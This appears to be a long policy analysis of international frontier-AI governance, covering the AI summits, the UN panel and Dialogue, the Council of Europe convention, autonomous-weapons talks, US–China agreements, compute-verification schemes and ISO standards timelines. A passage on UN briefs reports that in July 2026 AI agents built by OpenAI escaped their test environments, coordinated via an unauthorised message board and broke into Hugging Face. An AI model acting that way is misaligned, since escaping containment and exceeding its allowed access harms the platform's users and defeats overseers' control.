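Internal use is also growing fast. Epoch found that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. A rule whose duties begin when a company puts a model on the market would not cover that use, however quickly states adopted the rule. Its duties would have to begin earlier, such as at the end of training or when the company's own staff first use the model.

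## The AI summits and the United Nations process

Governments discuss frontier AI internationally on two main tracks. One is a series of summits, each hosted by a different country, which chooses whom to invite. The other runs through the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote. The summits have produced declarations, company promises and a recurring scientific report, and the UN has set up a scientific panel and an annual meeting. Neither track has produced a rule that legally binds a developer.

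### The gaps between summits are growing

| Summit | Opening day | Days since previous summit |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, United Kingdom | 1 November 2023 | – |
| Seoul, South Korea | 21 May 2024 | 202 |
| Paris, France | 10 February 2025 | 265 |
| New Delhi, India | 16 February 2026 | 371 |
| Geneva, Switzerland | 21 June 2027 | 490 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2028, day not yet known | – |

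Each gap between summits is 31% to 40% longer than the one before it. Dating the New Delhi summit from 19 February, when the heads of state met, instead of from its opening three days earlier would hardly change this. The last two gaps would then be 374 and 487 days.

A frontier model has set a new record about every 53 days. At that rate, about nine record-setting models should appear between the New Delhi and Geneva summits. Five had appeared by 9 November 2026, and the remaining 224 days leave time for about four more. Eight appeared between the Paris and New Delhi summits.

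Four gaps between summits are too few to establish a trend, and the gaps cannot keep growing at this rate for long. If the next gap were also a third longer, the summit after Geneva would fall in the spring of 2029. But Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates will hold it in 2028, so the gap cannot exceed 559 days. The lengthening probably has more to do with the hosts' calendars than with any decision to slow down. The Swiss government settled the Geneva summit's financing a month before formally offering to host, and the summit will still open sixteen months after that offer.

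Officials do meet between summits. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes a programme of preparatory events, the "Road to Geneva", for governments, companies and researchers. But the next summit also serves as a deadline. In Seoul, companies promised to publish safety plans before the Paris summit, which gave them less than nine months. A similar promise in New Delhi would have given them sixteen months before the Geneva summit.

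### What the summits agreed and what followed

At the Bletchley Park summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration set no limits on what developers could build, but the attending governments commissioned a scientific report on the risks, and leading companies agreed to let governments examine their models before release.

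The companies were slow to keep that promise. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), eight companies had agreed to "deepen" access to their future models. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 on four major developers that had agreed to testing before release. Three of them had still not given the UK's AI Safety Institute the access they had promised almost six months earlier. Later that year, the British and American institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, so the promise took about a year to have a visible effect, and only for some developers.

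The Seoul summit asked more of companies. Sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) sets out what they promised:

1. Each company publishes a safety framework explaining how it will measure the severe risks of its frontier models, such as misuse by criminals.
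2. The framework defines thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it.
3. The framework describes how the company will keep its models below those thresholds.
4. If the company cannot do so, it will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The last promise is the strongest of the summit series because it covers development as well as release, so a company that kept it would restrict even models that only its own staff use. But each company writes its own thresholds, taking advice from its home government "as appropriate", and decides for itself whether it has crossed one. Nobody can penalise a company that sets its thresholds too high or later raises them.

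Only some of the companies kept the commitment to publish. Four more joined after the summit, bringing the total to twenty, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. None of the twelve is Chinese, although Zhipu.ai had signed in Seoul and the organisers had presented the involvement of Chinese companies as a breakthrough. Some of the policies would probably have existed anyway, since companies began publishing them in September 2023, before Bletchley. The commitments therefore deserve credit more for spreading the practice to companies such as Naver, Cohere and G42 than for starting it.

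The Seoul commitments partly took effect within nine months, which is fast for international governance. In the same nine months, three models set records on Epoch's index, including the first two reasoning models, which a company writing its thresholds in mid-2024 could not have tested.

Governments promised less in Seoul than companies did. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). On the second day, a larger group of ministers agreed that a model's ability to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself, could pose severe risks. They also planned to develop shared thresholds for severe risks and discuss them before the Paris summit. China took part in that day's discussions in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to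 deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), but did not sign the ministers' statement.

The shared thresholds were never set. The French hosts renamed the event the AI Action Summit and moved its focus to investment, public-interest AI and the environment. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed the summit's main statement, on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States declined, as did the United Kingdom, which had hosted the Bletchley summit fifteen months earlier. The British government objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit.

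The United States and the United Kingdom signed on again in New Delhi, where more than eighty countries, including China, endorsed the summit's declaration. It relies on voluntary projects, such as a shared collection of tools for testing AI. Companies also made new voluntary commitments to publish data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. These measures are useful, but they do not address what a company should do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

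The United States and China both signed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, but neither text set thresholds or deadlines for frontier models. China did not sign the Seoul ministers' plan to set thresholds, and the next summit's host did not pursue it. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of progress, because governments can raise it by asking signatories to commit to less.

### How the UN track developed

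The UN track has moved in steps of ten or eleven months.

| Date | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2023 | The Secretary-General sets up an advisory body on AI | – |
| 22 September 2024 | Member states adopt the Global Digital Compact | 332 |
| 26 August 2025 | The General Assembly adopts resolution 79/325 | 338 |
| 1 July 2026 | The scientific panel publishes its preliminary report | 309 |
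| 6 July 2026 | The first Global Dialogue opens in Geneva | 5 |
| 8 September 2026 | The Dialogue's co-chairs publish their summary | 64 |
| 3 May 2027 | The second Global Dialogue opens in New York | 237 |

The advisory body consisted of experts from government, companies and universities. In September 2024 it recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Member states took up both ideas that month in the Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. They needed another eleven months to agree on how the panel and dialogue would work. The UN General Assembly set out the terms in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which it adopted without a vote.

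The panel's members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General picked candidates through an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, although it had let the resolution creating the panel pass by consensus six months earlier.

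Twelve record-setting models appeared in the 21 months between the Compact and the opening of the first Dialogue. In that time, member states set up the panel and the Dialogue, which produced their first outputs, but had not yet started negotiating any rule for frontier models. This part of the governance lag may not recur, because a later agreement would not have to wait for the two bodies to be created.

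The Geneva meeting was far broader than the invitation-only Bletchley summit. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, reports more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states.

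### What the Global Dialogue can decide

The Dialogue can discuss AI governance, but it cannot adopt a treaty, set a capability threshold, inspect a company or penalise a state. The resolution describes it as a platform for sharing experience and discussing cooperation. Its seven listed topics include safe and trustworthy AI, open-source software, human rights, and the gap between rich and poor countries in access to AI. It meets once a year for at most two days. *UN AI Governance*, a guide from the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital, calls it a discussion forum that will not produce binding outputs.

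The resolution also excludes military AI from the work of both the Dialogue and the panel. This is a serious limit for frontier models because the Dialogue can discuss only their civilian uses. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair its systems, but it can also help an army attack someone else's.

Each Dialogue ends with a summary that its two co-chairs write. States do not negotiate or vote on it, so it records the co-chairs' impression of where views are converging. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's digital technology office, the co-chairs in Geneva found four areas of emerging convergence:

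- AI holds great promise for development, provided countries weigh its benefits against its risks;
- unequal access to computing power, data and skills determines who can build and govern AI;
- developers and governments must respect human rights and protect children throughout the life of an AI system;
- no single government or company can govern AI alone.

None of the areas of convergence is a rule for frontier models. They also omit red lines, which are uses or capabilities that states would agree to prohibit. Guterres had named red lines as one of his four priorities when he addressed the meeting, according to IISD (2026), a research organisation that reports on UN negotiations.

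Even on human rights, delegations agreed less than the summary suggests. An EJIL: Talk! analysis of their submitted statements found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the one from the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. Japan's and Türkiye's statements also left out human rights, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The strongest shared theme was access to the technology. An agreement on access would help many countries, but it would do little to control dangerous capabilities and might spread them sooner.

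The second Dialogue has a harder job because the resolution requires its co-chairs to consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. The President of the General Assembly appointed the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, on 16 October 2026, 199 days before the meeting opens. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, notes, quoting the Geneva summary, that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

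The common understandings will not bind anyone either. They will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when the General Assembly can also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue. The Assembly could use the review to start negotiations on a binding text, but the resolution does not require it to.

The Security Council, the UN body with the power to bind states, has begun to consider frontier AI. On 23 September 2026, France convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes France's argument that advanced models make expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, which would bring them within the Council's responsibility for peace. Michael Kratsios, the White House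 science adviser, replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States and China each hold a veto, so the Council cannot adopt a binding rule on AI that either opposes.

### Keeping the evidence current

Both tracks depend on scientific reports that can go out of date within months. The *International AI Safety Report*, the older of the two, came out of the Bletchley summit. More than a hundred experts work on it under Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser, but the report's authors had full discretion over the content. The report makes no policy recommendations, which helps governments with opposing policies support it.

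The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025. By October, its leaders had decided that one edition a year was not enough. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) described developments that a government relying on the January edition would have missed. The 50% time horizon of the best systems had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August. Three companies had also released models with stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological or similar weapon.

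The solution was to publish shorter updates on parts of the subject. The *First key update* (2025) came out on 15 October and covered capabilities and their implications for risk. The *Second key update* (2025) followed on 25 November and covered technical safeguards and risk management. The next full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit. The updates cut the longest wait for new evidence in that cycle from just over twelve months to about eight and a half. Both came in the last four months of the cycle, and spacing them evenly would have cut the longest wait to about four months.

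The UN panel's mandate includes a similar arrangement. The panel must publish one summary report a year and present it at the Dialogue. It may also publish thematic briefs when it considers them necessary, and its co-chairs may update the General Assembly up to twice a year. The first report was preliminary, and a comprehensive one is due in 2027.

The briefs can inform governments sooner than the annual report. In July 2026, a group of AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Center on International Cooperation reports that the panel described the incident in a brief on AI agents published as the General Assembly's session opened in September. Governments therefore had an independent account within about two months, in time for the Security Council's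 meeting, rather than waiting until the following spring for the next annual report.

Extra briefs shorten the observational lag but not the institutional one, because the UN Dialogue still meets only once a year. The panel also has no power to demand information from companies, so its briefs will not reveal capabilities that developers do not disclose.

### Do the meetings lead to rules?

Supporters of the summits and the UN process argue that meetings prepare the ground for binding rules. States rarely accept limits on a technology until they agree on what it can do, and officials who know each other can negotiate faster in a crisis. United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) calls expert consensus a critical part of international cooperation on new technologies and notes that people often compare the AI panel with the UN's climate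 panel. Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's UN ambassador and a co-chair of the first Dialogue, hoped it would "spark AI's San Francisco moment" (ITU, 2026), a reference to the 1945 conference that wrote the UN Charter.

The delegates in San Francisco arrived with a draft that the major powers had prepared and a mandate to turn it into a treaty, and they finished in two months. The Dialogue's participants had neither a draft nor a mandate to write a treaty, so better relations among them could not have produced one in Geneva.

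The opposing view is that meetings replace agreement. A government can attend a summit, sign a general declaration and tell voters it is dealing with AI, which makes accepting real limits less urgent. Kratsios's statement gives this view some support, since he accepted dialogue on condition that it did not turn into governance. A government with that position wants a forum limited to discussion.

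The record partly supports both sides. If meetings build on one another, later texts should become more specific, and promises should survive a change of host. Company promises did become more specific between Bletchley, where they covered access to models, and Seoul, where they covered setting thresholds and halting development. The scientific report has also survived three more hosts with different priorities. Promises that would have constrained governments made much less progress. The Seoul ministers' thresholds lapsed at the next summit, and the New Delhi summit set no new ones.

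The strongest version of the argument that summits replaced binding limits is hard to prove, because it requires evidence that governments would have negotiated limits without the summits. There is no abandoned draft treaty on frontier models to suggest that they would have. The summits also did not prevent all treaty-making, since the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, completed a binding convention on AI in the same month as the Seoul summit. A weaker version is plausible, in which the summits make inaction less embarrassing for governments but do not cause it.

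The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every country gives the UN legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on anything substantial. Most member states have no frontier developers and mainly want access to AI. A rule on frontier models would need the consent of the few states that have such developers. A smaller group could agree on a rule sooner, but it would have less claim to speak for other countries.

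Forecasters should therefore count a summit or a Dialogue as progress in soft law when it produces a promise that someone later keeps. They should raise their estimated hazard rate for a treaty only slightly unless the meeting also produces a draft text or a mandate to negotiate one. If the common understandings due in May 2027 cover only access and training, forecasters will have little reason to expect a frontier treaty from the UN soon. If the understandings name dangerous capabilities and include a request for the General Assembly to negotiate limits, the estimated rate should go up. Even then, talks under a mandate from the Compact review could not start before September 2027, almost four years after Bletchley.

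## Binding agreements on AI and the US–China talks

Governments have finished one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on human rights and democracy, but it has not entered into force. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. The United States and China, home to almost all leading developers, have agreed on little more than a channel for handling AI incidents. None of these efforts limits which AI models a company may train. A treaty that did so would need a way to check compliance, which nobody has built.

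### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, began work on the convention in 2019. All 46 of its member states took part, along with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan but not China.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | A committee begins to study whether a treaty is feasible |
| 2022 | A successor committee starts drafting and negotiating |
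| 17 May 2024 | The Council of Europe adopts the text |
| 5 September 2024 | The convention opens for signature, and ten parties sign |
| 15 May 2026 | The EU ratifies, the first party to do so |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania becomes the 21st signatory |

Drafting the Council of Europe's AI convention took about two years, and ratification has been slower. The EU ratified it at a ministers' meeting in Moldova, two days before the second anniversary of its adoption (Council of Europe, 2026). Twelve record-setting models came out between the convention's opening for signature and the EU's ratification.

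The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Once it has them, it enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month waiting period. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database showed 21 signatures, one ratification and no date of entry into force. The Council's page also lists the EU as the only party. Even if four more states had ratified the next day, the convention could not have entered into force before February 2027.

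Some websites have wrongly reported that the Council of Europe's AI convention had enough ratifications to enter into force. An August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, gave the date as 1 November 2025 and listed the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified. The United Kingdom and Norway have only signed, and France has not signed separately from the EU. A forecaster who used that date in a reference class would record about 17 months from adoption to entry into force, when the true figure will be at least 32.

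The EU's ratification counts towards the five the convention needs, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not one. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately. Unless one does, the three must come from the fifteen non-EU member states that have signed, including the United Kingdom. If Andorra, Iceland, Norway and San Marino ratified, the convention would enter into force and bind the EU and those four small countries. The United States signed in September 2024 but has not ratified, and China has not signed, so forecasters will learn little about control over frontier models from the date the convention enters into force.

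### What the convention requires and leaves out

The convention sets seven principles, including human dignity, transparency and accountability, and turns them into duties for governments. If a welfare office uses an AI system to reject a claim, for example, the claimant must be able to get enough information to contest the decision and to complain to an authority. People who talk to a chatbot must be told that it is not human. Governments must also repeatedly assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, reduce those risks, and have the option of banning particular uses.

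Four features limit what it can do about frontier models:

- **National security.** Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law.
- **Defence.** The convention does not cover national defence at all.
- **Research and development.** The convention covers these only when testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
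- **Private companies.** Each party chooses whether to apply the convention's rules directly to companies or to take "other measures".

CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes the convention as covering the entire lifecycle of AI systems, but the convention's research exemption weakens that claim for frontier models. Training a model is research and development, so a dangerous ability that appears during training probably falls outside the convention until the developer tests or deploys the model in a way that affects people's rights.

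The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to companies through its 2024 AI Act. The EU's ratification of the convention therefore adds little to what EU law already requires of developers. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to private companies, and Ukraine has chosen other measures.

The drafters avoided rules about particular technologies so that the text would not go out of date. Marchant recommended this remedy for the pacing problem, and it seems to have worked, since reasoning models did not make any clause obsolete. But the convention has no capability threshold at which a developer must stop. A government could argue that frontier risks fall under the duty to assess and reduce risk, because a model able to help someone start a pandemic threatens the right to life, but other parties would not have to accept that reading.

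The convention's Conference of the Parties, made up of officials from the member states, will review how well each state carries out its duties and make recommendations, but it has no inspectors. On the five-level scale of governance, the convention could therefore become a treaty in force, but not one with working verification.

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. States discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The convention also has no exemption for weapons that their owners consider too important to restrict, which makes it a harder test than the Council of Europe's convention.

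The talks on lethal autonomous weapons began with informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Since then, their mandate has changed a few words at a time.

| Year | What states agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Discuss questions about the technology informally |
| 2016 | Set up a formal group of government experts |
| 2023 | Formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding |
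| 2026 | "Elaborate" an instrument by 2028 |

Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* quotes the 2023 mandate of the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, which allowed ten days of meetings in 2026. According to a UN transcript, the group's chair told delegates that it had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The UN disarmament office's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* notes that Guterres and the head of the Red Cross had called for a finished treaty by the end of that year.

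The parties met for a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the week. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority then backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the proposal's main verbs and nouns were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday, "protocol" became "instrument", which left open whether the result would be binding. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still called for states to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., that phrase had been removed and "negotiate" had become "elaborate".

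Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and blames both Russia and the United States. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports the same result and attributes the accusation to activists. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". That is defensible because states had previously agreed to work only on the elements of an instrument, not on the instrument itself. But the new mandate does not commit anyone to binding rules, and Russia or the United States can still veto the text in 2028.

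The weapons talks have gone twelve years without producing a treaty, so that figure is only a lower bound on how long a weapons treaty takes. A frontier AI treaty may still take less time, because the weapons talks are slowed by major military powers that want these weapons for themselves and benefit directly from delay. The consensus rule adds to the delay, but a different forum would not remove the underlying disagreement.

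States that want a ban can leave the consensus forum and write their own treaty, as others did for landmines. Such a treaty can change what armies regard as acceptable even if the countries with the largest armies don't join. This approach would do much less to govern frontier models, because a treaty without the United States and China would leave out almost every leading developer.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

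Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between January and November 2026. At their May summit, they agreed that their governments would start talks on AI. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported in July that officials planned to hold the talks before Xi's visit to Washington, and that they would be the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

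The later results differ in how firmly either government put them on record.

| Date | What came out | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| 26 September | A channel for handling AI-related incidents | Both governments announced it |
| September | A bilateral dialogue on AI | The United States announced it |
| 19 November | Agreement that some joint guardrails are needed | Trump's remarks |
| 19 November | AI should always stay under human control | China's account of the meeting |
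| 20 November | Humans must take part in military decisions made with AI | A US minister's television interview |

The incident channel has the strongest backing. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments announced it on the last day of Xi's visit, together with faster work on military crisis communications. Axios reported the bilateral dialogue the same month. The channel is a modest step, but it could matter in an incident like the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company, Beijing could have mistaken an accident for an American attack. To be useful, the channel needs named officials on each side and a shared definition of an incident. It does not need inspectors, which is probably one reason the two governments could agree on it.

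Xi's and Trump's general positions barely changed between the two summits. In September, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails, but Trump gave no details.

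The most specific claim came a day later from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. He told CNBC that both sides agree "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement. A week later, neither side had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

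The missing text matters because Bessent described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" in one sentence and only "major" operations in another. A system that shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for approval would break the broad version but might comply with the narrow one. "Involved" is also vague, because a general who orders a campaign is involved in it even if software picks every target. Joe Biden and Xi had gone further on paper in November 2024, when both governments' accounts recorded that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

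Events in Geneva give another reason for caution. On the Friday Bessent gave the interview, American and Russian diplomats were, by Løvold's account, weakening the text on autonomous weapons. Bessent's spoken principle required nothing of the United States, while a protocol would have restricted its weapons programmes. Forecasters should rank the Shenzhen statements below a joint declaration, the lowest of the five levels, until the two governments publish a common text. They could do so in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

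Stanford University's AI100 project, which assesses the state of AI every five years, took a bleaker view in its November report, shortly before Shenzhen. Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), a Russian newspaper article that relies on Japan's *Yomiuri*, reports that AI100 found that international safety talks had brought no progress, that the declarations had no legal or normative force, and that the United States and China each treat AI as a race they must win. "No progress" seems too strong, given the incident channel and the safety frameworks that companies published after Seoul. The conclusion that effective rules depend on these two countries is harder to dispute.

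### What a limit on frontier training would have to verify

If the two countries went further and agreed that nobody may start a training run above a certain size without an inspectorate's approval, each would want assurance that the other had no hidden run. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that computing power makes such assurance possible, because frontier training needs huge data centres and scarce chips. Many steps in making those chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods under nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

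Inspectors would have to check three things, for which Belfield collects methods:

- **Chips.** Manufacturers give each advanced chip a unique identity and enter it in a registry. Owners record every transfer, and auditors check a random sample.
- **Data centres.** Operators report how they use their chips. Inspectors visit to confirm that the chips are there and that nobody has tampered with them.
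- **Training runs.** Developers give notice of large runs in advance. Auditors send cryptographic puzzles to random chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run.

The puzzles reveal whether a chip is busy but nothing about what it is computing, which protects trade secrets and would make the checks easier for rivals to accept.

The number of chips a hidden run needs is a simple calculation. If a run takes $F$ arithmetic operations in total, each chip sustains $r$ operations a second, and the run lasts $t$ seconds, the developer needs

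$$N = \frac{F}{r\,t}$$

chips. Several governments have used $10^{26}$ operations as a threshold for extra scrutiny. Assume that Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, sustains about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. A 100-day run at the threshold then needs about 29,000 chips, which draw roughly 40 megawatts with cooling. Belfield expects that by 2030 a run could use 2,000 times as many operations and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Inspectors could hardly miss a site of that size, but they could miss ten sites of 4 megawatts each if developers learned to split a run between them.

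Random audits help with the smaller case. If a registry lists $M$ chips, a cheat has diverted $d$ of them, and auditors ask to see $k$ chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one missing chip is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{d}{M}\right)^k.$$

If 29,000 of five million registered chips were diverted, checking a sample of 500 would detect the diversion about 95% of the time. The sample can be this small because a frontier training run needs so many chips.

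The calculation fails for chips that were never registered. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it may legally buy because it was building its own, which he thought were many years behind. Slower chips make cheating more expensive but do not prevent it. The same run would take 116,000 chips that were each a quarter as fast as an H100, and auditors could not sample any of them unless Chinese manufacturers joined the registry.

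Chips sold before the registry began are another gap. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year, these older chips would still make up an eighth of it after three years, which could be hundreds of thousands of chips.

Belfield also assumes that capability will keep depending on ever larger training runs, and he concedes that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken his case. Developers can also gain capability by using more computing power when a model answers, so inspectors would have to monitor how companies run models as well as how they train them. Monitoring how models are run is harder because ordinary commercial use involves the same chips.

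### How long verification would take to build

Belfield estimated in 2024 that institutions of this kind "may take years or decades" to build, noting that the nuclear regime took decades. This is a judgement, and the range is too wide to put directly into a forecast. The order of the steps in his plan for an international AI agency is more informative. Governments first run safety evaluations of frontier models, then build a network of national AI safety institutes, and then agree on safeguards at the AI summits. The agency then monitors compliance, and trial inspections of data centres come last. If each step took a year and had to wait for the one before, inspections would start in the fifth year.

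He planned to build on an American executive order that required developers to report large training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. He also expected summits every six to twelve months. The gaps have since grown longer than that, and the summits stopped working on shared thresholds after Seoul.

Other parts need less diplomacy. A few manufacturers could start registering new chips before any treaty exists, and the United States already has a motive to track them because it restricts their export to China. But Beijing would probably see an American registry as a tool for enforcing those restrictions, and would have little reason to trust it as a neutral check on both sides. Belfield proposes offering access to advanced chips as a reward for accepting oversight, but the Commerce Department tightened China's access three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

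The total delay depends on when governments start building verification. Let $n$ be the years of negotiation, $f$ the years from a finished text to entry into force, and $v$ the years needed to build verification. If governments wait for the treaty to enter into force before they start building, a verified treaty takes $n + f + v$ years. If they start when negotiations open, it takes the larger of $n + f$ and $v$. With two years of negotiation and three years to entry into force, close to what the Council of Europe convention will need at best, and four years to build verification, the total is nine years if governments wait and five if they start early. But starting early means paying for inspectors and equipment before they know whether there will be a treaty to enforce.

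## Technical standards and codes of practice

Inspectors can check compliance only against specific requirements, and laws and treaties rarely contain enough detail. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", but a company that sells software for screening job applicants needs to know which tests to run and what score is good enough. Legislators usually leave such questions to technical standards.

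When the European Commission lists a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, the standard becomes "harmonised", and authorities must presume that a company following it complies with the matching parts of the law. Adam Leon Smith, who convenes an international working group on AI standards, points out that without harmonised standards companies have to show compliance in another way, which is more complex and expensive.

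A rule that relies on a technical standard has two dates, one for the law and one for the standard. If the law comes first, companies have duties but do not know exactly how to meet them, so the date $R$ on which the rule takes effect is closer to the date of the standard.

### How ISO makes a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), write many of the world's technical standards. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. A joint subcommittee called SC 42 handles AI. Since 5 October 2026, both organisations have followed a single set of directives, which divides the work on a standard into six main stages (ISO/IEC, 2026).

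| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members vote on starting the project, and at least four or five must supply experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair decides |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | No fixed period |
| Committee | Members comment on drafts until the chair judges that they have reached consensus | 8 to 16 weeks per draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote on the draft | 12 weeks |
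| Approval | National bodies vote on a final text without further technical changes | 6 weeks |
| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish | Up to 6 weeks |

By default, the votes and comment periods take 38 weeks in total, 26 of them after members have approved the project, and committees can skip some of these steps. Most of a project's time therefore goes into drafting and answering comments. An older ISO planning chart had tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months from approval of the proposal. The 24-month track allowed 11 months to prepare a draft for the enquiry vote, and the 36-month track allowed 23. Both then allowed about a year for translation, voting, comments and publication.

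The new directives abolish the three tracks. In May, ISO (2026) told its committees that every project must now reach the approval stage within 36 months. An international standard can get one extension of up to 12 months, and ISO and IEC automatically cancel any project that misses its limit. The remaining steps can take another 24 weeks, so the slowest permitted project would need about four and a half years. At one record every 53 days, about thirty record-setting models would appear in that time.

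*Updated ISO/IEC Directives* (2026), a blog post by a long-standing member of the ISO/IEC subcommittee on information security, warns that the deadline may lead committees to publish less mature standards because they lack time to resolve every comment. It also warns that a national body could deliberately delay a project it dislikes. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement in which no important group keeps up its opposition on a matter of substance, but a committee's leaders may proceed over such opposition if they cannot resolve it, so no single country has a veto. However, a delay that once would only have made a standard late can now end the project. This matters for frontier AI because experts from both the United States and China work in SC 42.

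### How long two AI standards took

ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI management systems, the policies and procedures through which an organisation controls its use of AI. It requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. ISO/IEC opened the project on 26 August 2020 and reached the draft stage on 9 November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ISO/IEC (2023) published the standard on 18 December 2023, 114 days after the due date it had set and just under 40 months after the project opened.

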